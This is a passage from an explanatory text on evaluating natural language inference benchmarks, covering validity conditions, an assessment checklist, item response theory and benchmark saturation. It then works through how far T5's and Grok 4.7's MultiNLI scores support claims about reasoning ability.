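The first condition requires items that cover the full range of language in the domain and test all the relevant skills. It also requires so few artifacts that a system can't get near human scores without those skills. Bowman and Dahl know of no simple way to test whether a benchmark meets this condition. They also doubt that collecting items that fool a particular model, as ANLI's designers did, would meet it, because the collection will leave out whatever that model already does well. A new model can then score higher because its mistakes differ from that model's, even if it makes just as many overall.

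Their example for the second condition is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some regulators have said yes. A fine-tuned model can learn from the training labels which answer annotators usually choose, while a person taking the test gives their own opinion. The model may then score higher than any individual person without understanding the sentences any better.

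Bowman and Dahl thought no benchmark for a difficult, broad task met all four conditions. MultiNLI fails the first condition because of its artifacts and the second because of its disputed labels. Even a benchmark that met all four would support only the first three steps, since the conditions concern one task in one domain.

Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, offer a longer checklist based on Kane's approach, with 16 questions grouped under six inferences. They worry that researchers can choose whichever checks suit the conclusion they want.

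| Inference | Questions to ask about the test |
|---|---|
| Domain definition | Does it describe its target tasks and domains in detail? Does it record the knowledge and skills each item needs? Have experts reviewed the items? |
| Evaluation | Does it score subtasks separately? Are the items hard enough to compare systems, and do they separate stronger systems from weaker ones? |
| Generalization | Could others reproduce the data collection and first results? Does it deal with disagreement between annotators? Does it give statistically significant results? |
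| Explanation | Does its design limit shortcuts? Does it include items unlike any training set it provides? Does it control difficulty? |
| Extrapolation | Does it encourage comparison with related tasks? Does it include basic tasks as a check? |
| Utilization | Does it help to make systems more useful? Does it discourage harmful biases? Does it encourage resistance to deliberate attacks? |

Sugawara and Tsugita accept that one test probably can't satisfy every item, but think it helps to know which evidence is missing. The checklist has gaps. No question covers whether a comparison with people is fair, and the three under "explanation" do more to prevent false passes than false fails. A test could satisfy all three and still use a label that the system can't interpret.

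### Why a saturated test stops separating strong systems

Bowman and Dahl's third condition becomes harder to meet as systems improve. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, shows why. It estimates the probability of a right answer as

*P* = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))),

where θ is the system's ability and β the item's difficulty. The guessing rate γ is the chance that a very weak system gets the item right, and α sets how sharply the probability rises with ability. The table uses two invented three-label items with γ = 1/3 and α = 1, and gives the probability of a right answer in per cent.

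| System's ability | Easy item (β = −3) | Hard item (β = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 51.3 | 33.6 |
| −3 | 66.7 | 34.1 |
| 1 | 98.8 | 58.5 |
| 2 | 99.6 | 74.8 |

The two weak systems differ in ability by as much as the two strong ones. The easy item separates the weak pair by 15 points but the strong pair by less than one, while the hard item does the reverse. A test is saturated when most of its items are too easy to separate the systems people want to compare. A few wrong labels can then affect scores more than a real difference in ability does.

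A test with more items can detect smaller improvements, but the number needed grows quickly as the improvements shrink. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that an improvement from 98% to 98.1% needs about a hundred times as many. The standard formula for comparing two independent percentages gives a factor of about twelve, which would still mean tens of thousands of items.

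Vania, Htut and colleagues applied the method to 29 datasets in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021). They used 18 models, each at five stages of fine-tuning, and measured how steeply each item's curve was still rising at the ability of the best model. SNLI, MultiNLI and CommitmentBank had some of the flattest curves at that point, so they were among the least useful for telling strong models apart. ANLI had many difficult items.

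MultiNLI was saturated for those models even though RoBERTa, at 89.7%, was below the human score of 92.0%. Saturation therefore doesn't mean a system has mastered the task. The strong models may have been getting the same easy items right and the same ambiguous ones wrong.

The prompted models of late 2026 don't fit this pattern. MultiNLI does separate them, but apparently not by ability. OLMo 3 32B beats Grok 4.7 by more than 17 points on MultiNLI and loses to it by 16 on ANLI. If both benchmarks measured only the same ability, the stronger model should do better on both, so at least one of them must also measure something else.

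### A model at the human baseline on MultiNLI

T5, a 2019 Google model, scored 92.2% on MultiNLI after fine-tuning, just above the human score of 92.0%. Someone might conclude from this that T5 reasons at human level.

The score is an accurate count of matching labels, with a margin of error of about half a point either way on nearly 10,000 test items. It is a less certain measure of how often T5 is right, because the labels themselves can change. ChaosNLI's larger vote changed about 5% of the labels in MultiNLI's development set, which could move a model's score by up to five points in either direction.

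The score would probably hold on new pairs from workers following the same instructions, but it might not hold on other NLI datasets, even similar ones. For example, BERT scored ten points lower on SNLI after training on MultiNLI than after training on SNLI.

The argument fails at the third step. RoBERTa and DeBERTa scored over 90% on MultiNLI but only about 70% on LoNLI's templates, so a fine-tuned model can come very close to T5's score and still fail on many simple inferences. T5 may have been better, but its MultiNLI score can't show that. To show it, T5 would need to do well on tests like HANS.

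If T5 passed those tests, the fourth step would still need evidence from elsewhere, because MultiNLI includes no planning and no long deductions.

The comparison with people is also not entirely fair, because T5 learned from almost 400,000 labelled examples and no human participant had anywhere near that many. The 0.2-point difference is too small to show that either did better.

The score shows at most that, on sentence pairs like MultiNLI's, T5 predicts the majority label about as accurately as the people in the baseline did. If T5 also did well on HANS and on new items with the usual cues removed, we could add that it draws many simple inferences from everyday sentences. To claim that it "reasons at human level", we would also need results from both T5 and people on other kinds of reasoning.

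### A model that scores poorly on MultiNLI

Grok 4.7 scored 71.8% on the same benchmark, about 20 points below the human baseline. Someone might conclude from this that the model reasons worse than people do.

Grok disagrees with MultiNLI's labels far more often than people do, at least with the prompt that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used. The gap of 20 points is too large to be explained by the score's margin of error, which is about four points. Disputed labels can't easily explain it either, unless Grok happened to choose the minority answer on a great many items. Whether the gap would remain with a different prompt is unknown.

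For a low score, the third step requires that the wrong answers come from bad inferences. Grok's other results make that doubtful, because a system that was poor at inference in general would be unlikely to score 88.8% on RTE, which has no separate neutral label, or to get the best ANLI score of the models compared. If Grok had a stricter standard than the annotators for what counts as entailment or contradiction, that would explain the results better. But ANLI uses the same three labels, so this can't be the full explanation unless the correct answers on ANLI depend less on how strict the annotators were.

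The fourth and fifth steps depend on the third, which is in doubt, so they are unsupported. The strongest conclusion we can draw is that Grok 4.7, with that prompt, is a poor substitute for MultiNLI's annotators. Someone who needs labels like theirs should choose another model or change the prompt.

A simple experiment could support a stronger conclusion. Researchers could explain the same-scene convention in Grok's prompt, include a few solved examples, and sort the remaining errors. If the score rose to about 90%, the original errors came mostly from a misunderstanding about the labels. If Grok still labeled plain contradictions as entailments on items where nearly all of 100 people agreed on the label, that would be good evidence of a weakness in drawing inferences from ordinary sentences.
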